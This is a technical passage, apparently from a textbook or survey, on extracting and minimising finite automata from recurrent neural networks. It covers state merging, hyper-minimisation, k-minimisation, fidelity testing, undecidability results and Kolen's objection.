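Merrill and Tsilivis avoid clustering, which can mix hidden states that the network treats differently. They start from a machine that makes no generalisations, then merge its states one pair at a time.

The starting machine is a prefix tree, which has one state for every prefix of the sampled strings. The string 0001, for instance, contributes states for the empty string, 0, 00, 000 and 0001. The network supplies a verdict for each prefix, and each state stores the hidden vector that the network holds at that point. Two states may merge if they meet both of these conditions:

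- Consistency: both accept or both reject.
- Similarity: the cosine of the angle between their hidden vectors is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance.

When two states merge, the surviving state keeps its own vector and takes over the arrows of both. If the states for 000 and 0001 merge, the arrow on 1 between them becomes a loop, and the machine can now read strings longer than any in the sample.

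Merging states under the consistency condition keeps every accepted string accepted, because the string's old path still exists and still ends in an accepting state. But merging can cause a rejected string to be accepted, so the condition does not guarantee that the network's classification of the sampled strings is preserved, although Merrill and Tsilivis present it as doing so. For example, in an automaton for the strings that don't contain 000, the states for the empty string and for 0 both accept. If they merge, the new state has two arrows on 0, one to itself and one to the state for 00. The machine is then nondeterministic, and it accepts 000 by following the loop. Only the similarity condition prevents this merge.

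They prove that similarity is reliable when the network is close to saturation. Suppose a network has d hidden units, and each hidden vector, scaled to length 1, lies within a distance ε of its nearest corner, scaled in the same way. If the cosine is at least 1 − κ and

√κ < √2 × (1/√d − ε),

then both vectors belong to the same corner, and so to the same state of the saturated network. Their networks had 100 units and their usual tolerance was κ = 0.01, so the guarantee applies if ε is below about 0.029. Two corners that differ on a single unit out of 100 have a cosine of 0.98, which falls just short of the required 0.99.

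For each Tomita grammar, one method built a tree from 300 strings of ten symbols, merged its states, and minimised the result with Hopcroft's algorithm. This was repeated with five different samples, and the machines were tested on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. The method found the correct DFA every time on grammars 1 to 6. On grammar 7 it did so in three runs out of five, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. K-means with 20 clusters also succeeded on grammars 1 to 6 but reached only 57% accuracy on grammar 7.

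On grammar 2, a tolerance of κ = 0.5 merged too many states and left a machine that accepts only the empty string. A stricter κ of 0.01 gave a correct machine with many redundant states, which exact minimisation then removed. A tolerance that is too strict is therefore better than one that is too loose, because minimisation can merge the remaining redundant states but cannot undo a wrong merge.

The same approach works for networks that read real numbers instead of symbols. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* labels each arrow with a range of numbers and stores a box of hidden vectors for each state. Two states that both accept or both reject are merged if the angle between the centres of their boxes is small enough. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on all test inputs, for the seven Tomita grammars and for versions of them that use numbers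 from −10 to 10 instead of symbols. These results replace those in an earlier version of the paper, which used merging and minimisation code that contained errors.

Hong, Segre and Wang (2022) let users of *AdaAX* decide how much fidelity to give up. The method finds small sets of hidden states from patterns in the input and gradually merges them into larger states. They report higher fidelity and much smaller automata than earlier methods on both synthetic and real data. Fidelity is measured on data, so a limit on its loss gives little assurance about kinds of string that the data lack. The same caution applies to the earlier, smaller hypotheses that Ye and colleagues returned from their query learner.

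### Why the merging order matters

Exact equivalence is transitive. If A accepts the same strings as B, and B the same strings as C, then A accepts the same strings as C. Closeness within a tolerance is not transitive, because A can be within the tolerance of B, and B of C, while A and C differ by more than the tolerance.

Take three accepting states whose hidden vectors lie in one plane, at angles of 0°, 7° and 14°, and let κ = 0.01. The cosine of 7° is 0.993, so A and B may merge, and so may B and C. The cosine of 14° is 0.970, so A and C may not. The outcome depends on which merge comes first:

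| First merge | Vector that survives | Next comparison | Final number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A into B | 7° | B and C are 7° apart, so they merge | 1 |
| B into A | 0° | A and C are 14° apart, so they stay separate | 2 |

Tolerances based on behaviour have the same weakness. If states A and B disagree on 1% of strings, and B and C on a different 1%, then A and C disagree on 2%. In a long chain of such states, the first and last may disagree on almost all strings.

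Merrill and Tsilivis acknowledge that the order of merging can change their result. They argue that it won't matter in practice if the tolerance is strict enough, because the vectors they merge are then nearly identical. This is right when the hidden states form tight groups with wide gaps between them. It fails when there are no clear gaps between groups, and networks with hidden states like that are also the ones that produce errors.

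### Hyper-minimisation

Hyper-minimisation allows errors but still uses a transitive relation between states. Two languages are almost equal if they differ on finitely many strings, and two states are almost equivalent if the languages accepted from them are almost equal. Almost-equivalence is transitive because the union of two finite sets of differences is finite. A DFA is hyper-minimal if every smaller DFA differs from it on infinitely many strings.

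Not all almost-equivalent states should be merged. Holzer and Maletti (2010), in *An n log n Algorithm for Hyper-Minimizing a (Minimized) Deterministic Automaton*, distinguish preamble states, which only finitely many strings reach, from kernel states, which infinitely many strings reach. Merging a preamble state into an almost-equivalent state changes the verdict on finitely many strings at most. Merging two kernel states that differ on even one continuation would generally change infinitely many verdicts, since that continuation can follow infinitely many beginnings. A minimal DFA is therefore hyper-minimal exactly when no pair of almost-equivalent states includes a preamble state, a characterisation that *Optimal Hyper-Minimization* (2011) also uses.

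The algorithm first minimises the machine with Hopcroft's algorithm. It then finds the kernel states by looking for cycles, because a state is in the kernel if some cycle leads to it. To find almost-equivalent states, it looks for two states whose arrows lead to the same states, ignoring their verdicts. It merges them, redirects the arrows, and looks again. This kind of search can miss equivalent states on an unminimised machine with cycles, as it did on the eight clusters. After minimisation it finds every almost-equivalent pair, because two such states must reach the same state after every long enough string.

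The ten-state machine that wrongly rejects only 10100 shows the steps. Its states c0 to c5 follow the prefixes of 10100, and q0 to q3 form the correct machine:

1. c5 and q2 both lead to q3 on 0 and to q0 on 1. Only their verdicts differ, so c5 merges into q2.
2. c4 now leads to q2 and q0, as q1 does, so it merges into q1.
3. c3 then matches q0, c2 matches q1, c1 matches q0, and finally c0 matches q0.

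Each of the six copies is a preamble state, since only one string reaches it, and each merges into a kernel state. The result is the correct four-state machine.

Holzer and Maletti's example has 15 states, nine of which are in the kernel. Hyper-minimisation removes three states but leaves three pairs of almost-equivalent states in place, because both states in each pair are in the kernel.

Their algorithm takes time of order m log n for a machine with m arrows and n states. It saves time by always merging the state that represents fewer original states into the one that represents more, the reverse of Hopcroft's smaller-half rule. They also show that any minimisation problem can be turned into a hyper-minimisation problem in linear time, so a faster hyper-minimiser would also give a faster minimiser. Gawrychowski, Jeż and Maletti (2011), in *On minimising automata with errors*, give the time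 as m log² n on an ordinary computer model, and m log n with randomised hashing or special memory access.

Hyper-minimisation suits extracted machines with start-up effects. For grammars 3, 4 and 7, it would remove the one or two extra states from the machines that misclassified only strings shorter than three symbols. In the smallest DFA for each Tomita grammar, infinitely many strings reach each state and no two states are almost equivalent. So if an extracted machine gets only finitely many strings wrong, hyper-minimisation turns it into the correct DFA.

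A hyper-minimal DFA may differ from the original on finitely many words, but that number can be very large. A DFA that stores a dictionary accepts a finite set of words, so its hyper-minimal version has one state and rejects every word. Hyper-minimisation removes exceptions that the network really makes as well as those that the extraction introduced, so fidelity may fall.

### Limiting errors to short strings

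K-minimisation limits the length of the strings on which the reduced machine may differ from the original. The user chooses a number k, which is unrelated to the K of k-means. Two machines are k-similar if they agree on every string of length k or more, and a k-minimal machine is the smallest that is k-similar to the original.

Gawrychowski and colleagues define the distance d(p, q) between two states as the smallest k such that every word of length k or more is accepted from both states or from neither. The distance is 0 if the states are equivalent, and otherwise one more than the largest distance between the states that p and q reach on the same symbol. In a machine with n states, the distance is either infinite or less than n.

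The position of a state also matters, because a wrong continuation adds to the length of whatever came before it. Let the in-level of a state be the length of the longest string that leads to it, which is infinite for kernel states. Two states may merge if

d(p, q) + min(k, in-level of p, in-level of q) ≤ k.

The algorithm always merges the state with the lower in-level into the other. In the ten-state machine, c0 has in-level 0 and distance 6 from q0, since the two differ on the five-symbol string 10100. State c5 has in-level 5 and distance 1 from q2. The in-level and distance of every copy add up to exactly 6, so the machine keeps all ten states for k up to 5 and drops to four at k = 6.

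K-similarity between states is not transitive. Let k = 5, and let p and q be kernel states that differ only on the empty string. The sum for p and q is 1 + 5 = 6, which exceeds k, so they must stay separate. A state r with in-level 1 that differs from both only on continuations of at most one symbol can merge with either. Gawrychowski and colleagues prove that the final number of states is the same whichever merges the algorithm chooses, but the accepted strings and the number of errors can differ.

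The method runs in O(m log² n) time. It records the distances between states in a set of trees, from which a program can compute the size of the k-minimal machine for every k in one linear pass. A researcher can therefore see which values of k shrink the machine before choosing one. Randomly reversing 0.25% of the verdicts on strings of up to 15 symbols can expand the four-state machine to more than a thousand states. Reducing it with k = 16 brings it back to four. However, with k that large, the reduction may change the verdict on any of the 65,535 binary strings of up to 15 symbols, which may be the only strings anyone uses.

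### One wrong arrow

Neither method reduces the machine in which cluster 4 leads to cluster 3 on the symbol 1 instead of to cluster 1. The string 1001 leads from state 3 to state 1 but from state 4 to the rejecting trap, so states 3 and 4 differ on 1001w for every string w that the machine accepts from state 1. There are infinitely many such strings, so the distance between the two states is infinite. The distance between every other pair is also infinite, so the machine keeps its six states for every k. It would keep them even if the pairs were almost equivalent, because every state belongs to the kernel.

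Merging states 3 and 4 can repair the machine, but it matters which one survives:

| Treatment of states 3 and 4 | States after exact minimisation | Strings of length 15 wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both | 6 | 1,627 |
| Merge 4 into 3 | 4 | none |
| Merge 3 into 4 | 4 | 4,767 |
| Merge them and keep the arrows of both | 4 | none |

If state 3 remains, the wrong arrow disappears with state 4, and states 1 and 2 then become equivalent. If state 4 remains, its wrong arrow becomes a loop. The machine then ignores a 1 that follows a single 0, and it rejects 0100. It has the right number of states but makes nearly three times as many errors as before.

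The last row follows Merrill and Tsilivis's rule. The merged state has two arrows on 1, one to state 2 and one to itself. A nondeterministic machine accepts a string if any path for it ends in an accepting state, so the correct arrow is enough to accept the strings that were wrongly rejected. The subset construction and exact minimisation then give the correct DFA. The rule succeeds here because the wrong arrow caused only false rejections. If it had caused false acceptances, keeping both arrows would not have removed them.

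Whether the merge happens depends on the hidden vectors. If the network treats the two groups alike and the clustering produced a wrong transition, the vectors of states 3 and 4 are probably close, and the similarity condition will allow the merge. If the network itself miscounts after 101, it has to keep the two groups apart, and a strict tolerance will prevent the merge and preserve the six-state machine, which is then faithful to the network.

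### Limiting both size and errors

A researcher may want a machine with at most s states that gets at most m strings wrong. Gawrychowski and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a machine exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can decide this in polynomial time.

Their proof starts from graph colouring. A graph is 3-colourable if each point can be given one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Deciding whether a graph is 3-colourable is NP-complete. From a graph with V points and E lines, they build a DFA with V + 14 states. Each point becomes a state, and each line becomes an input symbol. A line's symbol leads from the states of its two end points to two different states, and from the states of all other points to a third. All the point states are almost equivalent, so merging any of them causes only finitely many errors.

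If only 14 states are allowed, the V point states must merge into three, one for each colour. Each merged state has only one arrow for each line symbol, so each line adds one wrong string for every point not on it. No choice of merges can avoid these E × (V − 2) errors. If the merges follow a proper colouring, the two ends of each line are in different merged states, and there are no further errors. If two joined points share a merged state, their common arrow can't be right for both, which adds two errors.

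A graph of four points, all joined to each other, has six lines, so its DFA has 18 states and the limit is 12 errors. The graph can't be coloured with three colours, so no 14-state machine stays within the limit.

The difficulty comes from fixing the size and the errors together. Gawrychowski and colleagues note that an efficient algorithm can find a machine with the fewest errors among all hyper-minimal ones. The corresponding problem for k-minimal machines is again NP-complete.

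Counting wrong strings also gives every string equal weight. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata from Confidence Oracles* (2023) instead looks for the smallest automaton within a distance η of the source, where the distance depends on how probable the strings are. It ignores strings above a length chosen so that their total probability is at most η. The remaining problem closely resembles finding the smallest automaton that fits a finite set of examples, which Pitt and Warmuth showed to be NP-hard even to approximate. The paper uses general-purpose constraint solvers for this problem, which keep the error within the bound but may take longer than polynomial time.

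### Networks that output probabilities

Many networks, including language models, assign a probability to a string instead of accepting or rejecting it. The corresponding machine is a weighted automaton, which keeps a vector of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix for each symbol it reads, and turns the final vector into one number.

Weighted automata can also be reduced approximately. The method starts from L*'s table, extended to all row and column strings, with each entry holding the probability of the row string followed by the column string instead of 0 or 1. The smallest weighted automaton has as many states as the rank of this table, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. An approximate method replaces the table with a nearby one of lower rank and builds a smaller automaton from that. Merrill and Tsilivis cite work by Lacroce, Panangaden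 and Rabusseau (2021) that extracts weighted automata from recurrent networks by a spectral method of this kind. Small changes in the weights of such an automaton usually cause small changes in the probabilities of short strings, whereas one wrong arrow can make a DFA misclassify infinitely many strings.

Researchers have also extended hyper-minimisation to deterministic weighted automata, as *Hyper-Minimization for Deterministic Register Automata* (2026) notes. That paper extends it to register automata, which can read an infinite alphabet because they store input values and compare them with later ones.

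## Checking the minimised machine against the network

After any reductions, the last step is to compare the resulting machine with the network. If tests of the minimiser's code have found no bugs, any disagreement comes from the extraction or from a lossy reduction.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the share of strings on which the machine and the network agree, and it limits how far their accuracies can differ. Because each can only accept or reject a string, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If the machine's accuracy is a and the network's is b, they disagree on a fraction of strings between |a − b| and (1 − a) + (1 − b). When both are 99% accurate, fidelity is between 98% and 100%. If one is always right, fidelity equals the other's accuracy.

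An extracted machine can be far more accurate on long strings than the network it came from. Wang and colleagues trained a network for the fourth Tomita grammar on strings of 3 to 15 symbols. After 40 passes through the training data, the network classified every short test string correctly, but it got fewer than 1% of 100,000 random 200-symbol strings right. Another 30 passes didn't help. The machine extracted from it classified all the long strings correctly, so its fidelity to the network on those strings was below 1%.

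The network certainly failed, but the machine's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Almost every random string of 200 symbols contains 000, so a machine that rejected every string would also have scored 100%.

The right measure depends on what the machine is for. Kolen accepts that the network's inner workings may not matter to an engineer who wants a finite-state machine and then discards the network. That engineer should look at accuracy. Someone who wants to know what the network does should look at fidelity, because a machine that corrects the network's mistakes describes it badly.

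### How many strings to test

Let d be the probability that the machine and the network disagree on a random string. A researcher estimates d by drawing n independent strings and counting disagreements. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the estimate is off by more than α is at most

2e^(−2nα²).

Setting this equal to γ and solving for n gives the sample size that Ye and colleagues use, with the natural logarithm:

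n = log(2/γ) / (2α²).

An error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence corresponds to α = 0.01 and γ = 0.05. Log 40 is about 3.689, and dividing it by 0.0002 gives 18,445 strings. If the machine and the network disagree on 1.5% of that sample, the true rate lies between 0.5% and 2.5% with 95% confidence. Halving α quadruples the required sample size. Ye and colleagues chose α = 0.0005 and γ = 0.001, which requires about 15.2 million strings.

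If no disagreement appears, a much smaller sample is enough to rule out a large disagreement rate d. If d were at least ε, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n strings would be at most e^(−εn). So 300 strings without a disagreement rule out d ≥ 0.01 with 95% confidence.

Neither formula depends on the number of states or hidden units, but both assume that the strings were not used to build or choose the machine. A researcher who extracts five machines and keeps the one that scores best on the sample breaks this assumption, because the best score may be partly luck. Dividing γ by five corrects for this and raises the required sample from 18,445 strings to 26,492. Ye and colleagues had a similar problem, because their learner tests a new machine in every round. They allow a failure probability of δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second and so on, so the total never exceeds δ. Their samples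 grow from round to round because the allowed probability shrinks.

### Which strings to test

The disagreement rate depends on how the researcher draws the strings. Take the correct machine for the fourth Tomita grammar and a one-state machine that rejects everything:

| Random strings | Share on which the two machines disagree |
|---|---|
| 15 symbols | 32% |
| varying length, 99 symbols on average | 12.5% |
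| 200 symbols | 0.000006% |

The middle row uses the distribution of Ye and colleagues. At each step, the string ends with probability μ = 0.01 and otherwise gains a symbol chosen uniformly at random. Each string of n symbols over an alphabet of k symbols has probability μ((1 − μ)/k)^n.

On strings of 200 symbols, no sample of practical size would distinguish the two machines. The Hoeffding bound would still hold, but only for strings drawn in the same way. The sample should therefore resemble the strings for which the researcher wants to rely on the machine. If the network accepts only a tiny share of random strings, the researcher should also test accepted and rejected strings separately.

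Strings close to the boundary between acceptance and rejection are especially useful for testing. Michalenko and colleagues produced rejected strings for training by swapping characters in an accepted string until it no longer belonged to the language, and the same method works for testing. For example, the six-state machine with one wrong arrow accepts 10101 but wrongly rejects 10100, which differs only in the last symbol. The equivalence test that Weiss and colleagues built into L* searches directly for such disagreements between machine and network instead of relying on a sample to contain one.

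Agreement on long strings needs a separate test. A correct machine for the fourth Tomita grammar would agree with Wang and colleagues' network on all the short test strings and on fewer than 1% of those with 200 symbols. Sampling from a distribution with an average length of 99 symbols doesn't cover very long strings. Only about four strings in 100,000 exceed 1,000 symbols, so a sample of 18,445 would probably contain one or none. It is safer to choose several lengths, some well beyond the training range, and draw a full sample at each.

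In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up to 1,000 symbols. But a good result may not last if training continues. Wang and colleagues' network for the third grammar was perfect on short strings after 40, 50, 60 and 70 training passes, while its accuracy on 200-symbol strings was 81%, 100%, 96% and 86%.

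### Repeating the extraction

The smallest DFA for a language is unique up to the naming of its states, so a researcher can check extracted automata against each other without labels. The researcher repeats the extraction with a different number of clusters, a different grid, new sample strings or a newly trained network, then minimises each result and numbers its states breadth-first. If two of the resulting state tables differ in even one row, the automata accept different languages.

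When the tables differ, Hopcroft and Karp's equivalence check finds a string that only one of the machines accepts. Running the network on that string shows which machine misclassifies it. Some disagreement is normal, since a quarter of Wang and colleagues' extractions on the Tomita grammars failed.

If several settings give the same minimal machine for one network, the machine is unlikely to be an accident of one partition, but the settings can still share an error. Repeated extractions from Wang and colleagues' data, for example, could all produce the same surplus start-up states, and partitions that are all too coarse can produce the same machine that accepts everything. Agreement between clustering and a query method is stronger evidence, because the two tend to fail in different ways. If separately trained networks give the same machine, they have probably learned the same rule, though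 it may be the wrong one.

Blair and Pollack give a condition under which an extracted machine is provably exact. Their construction starts with two groups of hidden states, those the network accepts and those it rejects. Each round splits the groups according to where each symbol takes their states, as Moore's method does, but on the continuous set of hidden states instead of a finite table. An arrow runs from one group to another if at least one hidden state makes that step.

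If every group has only one arrow for each symbol after some round, the arrow from the group containing the network's current hidden state always leads to the group containing its next one. The machine's state therefore matches the network's group on every string, and no later round splits any group. For the fourth Tomita grammar, Blair and Pollack's procedure stopped in this way after three rounds, with four groups.

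A computer can only approximate the continuous set with a grid, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the machines that Blair and Pollack extracted. Their networks for grammars 2, 3 and 7 still showed no sign of a finite machine after 10,000 passes through the training data.

### Why exact agreement is hard to prove

No general algorithm can replace these tests, because equivalence between a network and an automaton is undecidable. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove this with a network that simulates an arbitrary computer program. While the program runs, the network gives the string of n a's probability 1/2^(n+1). A one-state automaton gives these probabilities for every n, so the two match if and only if the program never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. The same argument shows that no algorithm can compute any distance between such networks and automata.

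If the network's probabilities are known to sum to 1, an algorithm can decide whether the network and a probabilistic automaton differ by more than c in the probability they give to at least one string. It goes through the strings until it has covered at least 1 − c of the total probability under each model. Every remaining string has a probability of at most c under both models, so they can't differ by more than c on it. This measure is not very informative about long strings, because their individual probabilities are tiny.

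Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that the comparison is NP-hard even when it is limited to strings up to a given length. They encode a logical formula in the automaton so that a string, read as a list of true and false values, gets a higher probability the more of the formula's clauses it satisfies. The network gives all strings of the same length the same probability, so the largest difference between the two shows whether some string satisfies the whole formula. The network in this proof is simple enough to need only two bits per number.

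These results concern networks that output probabilities, and the undecidability proof assumes rectified linear units with unlimited precision. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether equivalence is also undecidable for units such as tanh. On a real computer, the number of hidden states is finite, so the comparison is possible in principle, but there are far too many states for it to be practical.

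### Kolen's objection and the replies

Kolen objected that neighbouring hidden states may drift apart, and that the extracted machine may depend on how the researcher divides the hidden space. Both problems arise because minimisation compares states by their future outputs, while clustering groups them by distance. Kolen considers clustering reasonable in a network without recurrence, where each layer keeps neighbouring points together.

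Kolen's two examples are less damaging than they first appear. The three-unit network whose hidden states spread out reads no input symbols. In the other example, a point rotating at one speed produces at most three kinds of sequence, each a run of one symbol followed by a run of the other. The language that needs a stack appears only when Kolen pools points of many speeds. The observer in that example also chooses which outputs to record. A network that accepts or rejects strings itself determines which states accept and which reject, and Blair and Pollack's construction derives all further divisions from that one. Grids and k-means don't derive their divisions this way, so the objection still applies to them.

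The main theoretical reply is a theorem in Casey's *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (1996). It applies to robust networks, which still compute correctly when their hidden state is slightly disturbed. The textbook section *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* explains how such a network must mirror the smallest DFA. Each DFA state has its own closed region of hidden space, which overlaps no other region and contains more than isolated points. If the network reads a symbol while its hidden state is anywhere in the region for state q, the hidden state moves into the region for the DFA's next state.

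Neighbouring hidden states may still drift apart, as Kolen described, but this can change a verdict only if they end up in different regions.

The theorem also explains why a fine enough grid works. Hidden values are bounded, so a finite number of disjoint closed regions must lie at least some distance D > 0 apart. With N units that range from 0 to 1, a grid with q intervals per unit has cells of diagonal √N/q. If q > √N/D, no cell can touch two regions. Every cell that the breadth-first search reaches then stands for one DFA state and has correct arrows, so minimisation returns the smallest DFA. With four units and D = 0.2, any q above 10 is enough.

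Casey also concluded that networks with noise in their hidden values can perform only finite-state computations. The first proof was faulty, and Casey published a corrected one in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998). In *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, Maass and Orponen showed that even arbitrarily small noise reduces the computing power of a broader class of systems to that of finite automata.

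Casey's theorem helps only if the network is robust, and high test scores don't establish that. Blair and Pollack's networks for grammars 2, 3 and 7 had learned all their training strings but apparently weren't robust models of any DFA.

The experiments on initial conditions are a weaker reply to Kolen, whose concern was whether neighbouring hidden states in one trained network stay together. Wang and colleagues trained ten networks per grammar and found that, with enough clusters, training from different starting vectors usually leads to the same machine. Testing Kolen's concern requires disturbing the hidden state partway through a string and checking whether later classifications change. Oliva and Lago-Fernández ran such a test, but on a network that they had trained with noise.

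### Comparing hidden states with DFA states

A machine may agree with a network on every tested string even if the network is organised differently inside. Michalenko and colleagues tested for such a difference by predicting the true DFA's state from the network's hidden state. For DFAs with up to 14 states, a linear classifier predicted the state as well as more flexible classifiers did.

Because the predictions were not very accurate, they merged the DFA's states in pairs, each time choosing the merge that improved accuracy most. Fewer categories are always easier to predict, so they compared the result with random merges, which did worse. In a DFA for simple email addresses, the early merges joined states that read the same letters, a to d, at different places in the address. In a DFA for dates, the early merges joined states at the same position in the string.

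Any two states of a minimal DFA have a distinguishing string, so a network that reached exactly the same hidden state for both would get at least one continuation wrong. The classifier's errors don't prove that the hidden states are the same, because the classifier may have missed a small difference that the network uses.

Michalenko and colleagues also tested the DFA's transitions, and this test works equally well on an extracted machine. They predicted the DFA state from the network's current hidden state, followed the DFA's transition for the next symbol, and checked whether the result matched the state predicted from the network's next hidden state. A machine that passes this test follows the network step by step. Comparing only the accept or reject verdicts at the end of each string can't establish this.

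In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) applied a similar test to 15 small transformers trained to predict symbols from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The process had four hidden states and a known transition table. In the easy version the symbols almost identify the hidden state, and in the hard version they reveal little about it. All the transformers predicted almost as well as the best possible predictor.

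X grouped the transformers' internal activations into four clusters and estimated the probabilities of moving between them. The table gives the divergence of these estimates from the true probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match. The control with shuffled labels gives the divergence expected by chance. For the last column, X replaced the activations at one position with those from another string. The column shows how much more the output changed when the replacement came from a different cluster than when it came from the same one.

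| Version | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled labels | Extra change from a different cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.227 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.072 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.002 |

In the hard version, the clusters recovered no more of the transition structure than chance would, although the transformers still predicted well. The best predictor for such a process tracks the probability of each hidden state, and these probabilities vary continuously, so a transformer can do the task without forming four separate clusters. In the easy version, an untrained transformer gave almost as good a table as a trained one, so the clusters reflected the input and the architecture more than anything learned.

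Running the same extraction on an untrained network would also be a useful control for recurrent networks, because it shows how much of the machine appears without training. With small random weights, an untrained network's hidden state depends mostly on the latest symbols, so its clusters may already look like the states of a simple DFA.

The transformer experiments were small, using models with two layers. The clustering received the correct number of states, and X matched the clusters to the true states. X makes no claim about large language models.

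### Whether a person can read the machine

A minimised machine can pass every test and still be hard to understand. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, point out that following a string through the states shows the path it took but not which symbols affected the result. They look for the smallest sets of positions whose symbols determine whether the machine accepts the string, whatever symbols are in the other positions.

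The four-state machine for strings without 000 rejects 100001. The zeros at positions 2, 3 and 4 are enough to guarantee this, as are those at positions 3, 4 and 5. Cuartas Granada and colleagues also look for the smallest changes that reverse the result. Here the smallest changes are to position 3, to position 4, or to positions 2 and 5 together. Each of these affects at least one position in every sufficient set. This holds in general, so a program can compute the smallest changes from the sufficient sets, or the sufficient sets from the smallest changes.

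Such explanations can be short even when the machine is huge. The smallest DFA for the strings whose twentieth symbol from the end is 1 has 1,048,576 states, but a single position is enough to explain why it accepts or rejects any string of 20 or more symbols. Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove that for some families of languages, the smallest DFA grows exponentially while every explanation stays below a fixed size.

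Explanations can also expose an extraction error. The machine with one wrong arrow rejects 10100, and the only minimal explanation consists of positions 1, 2, 4 and 5. Changing any one of these symbols makes the machine accept the string. A rule against 000 can't depend on a 1 at the start, so a reader who expected that rule would know to run 10100 through the network.
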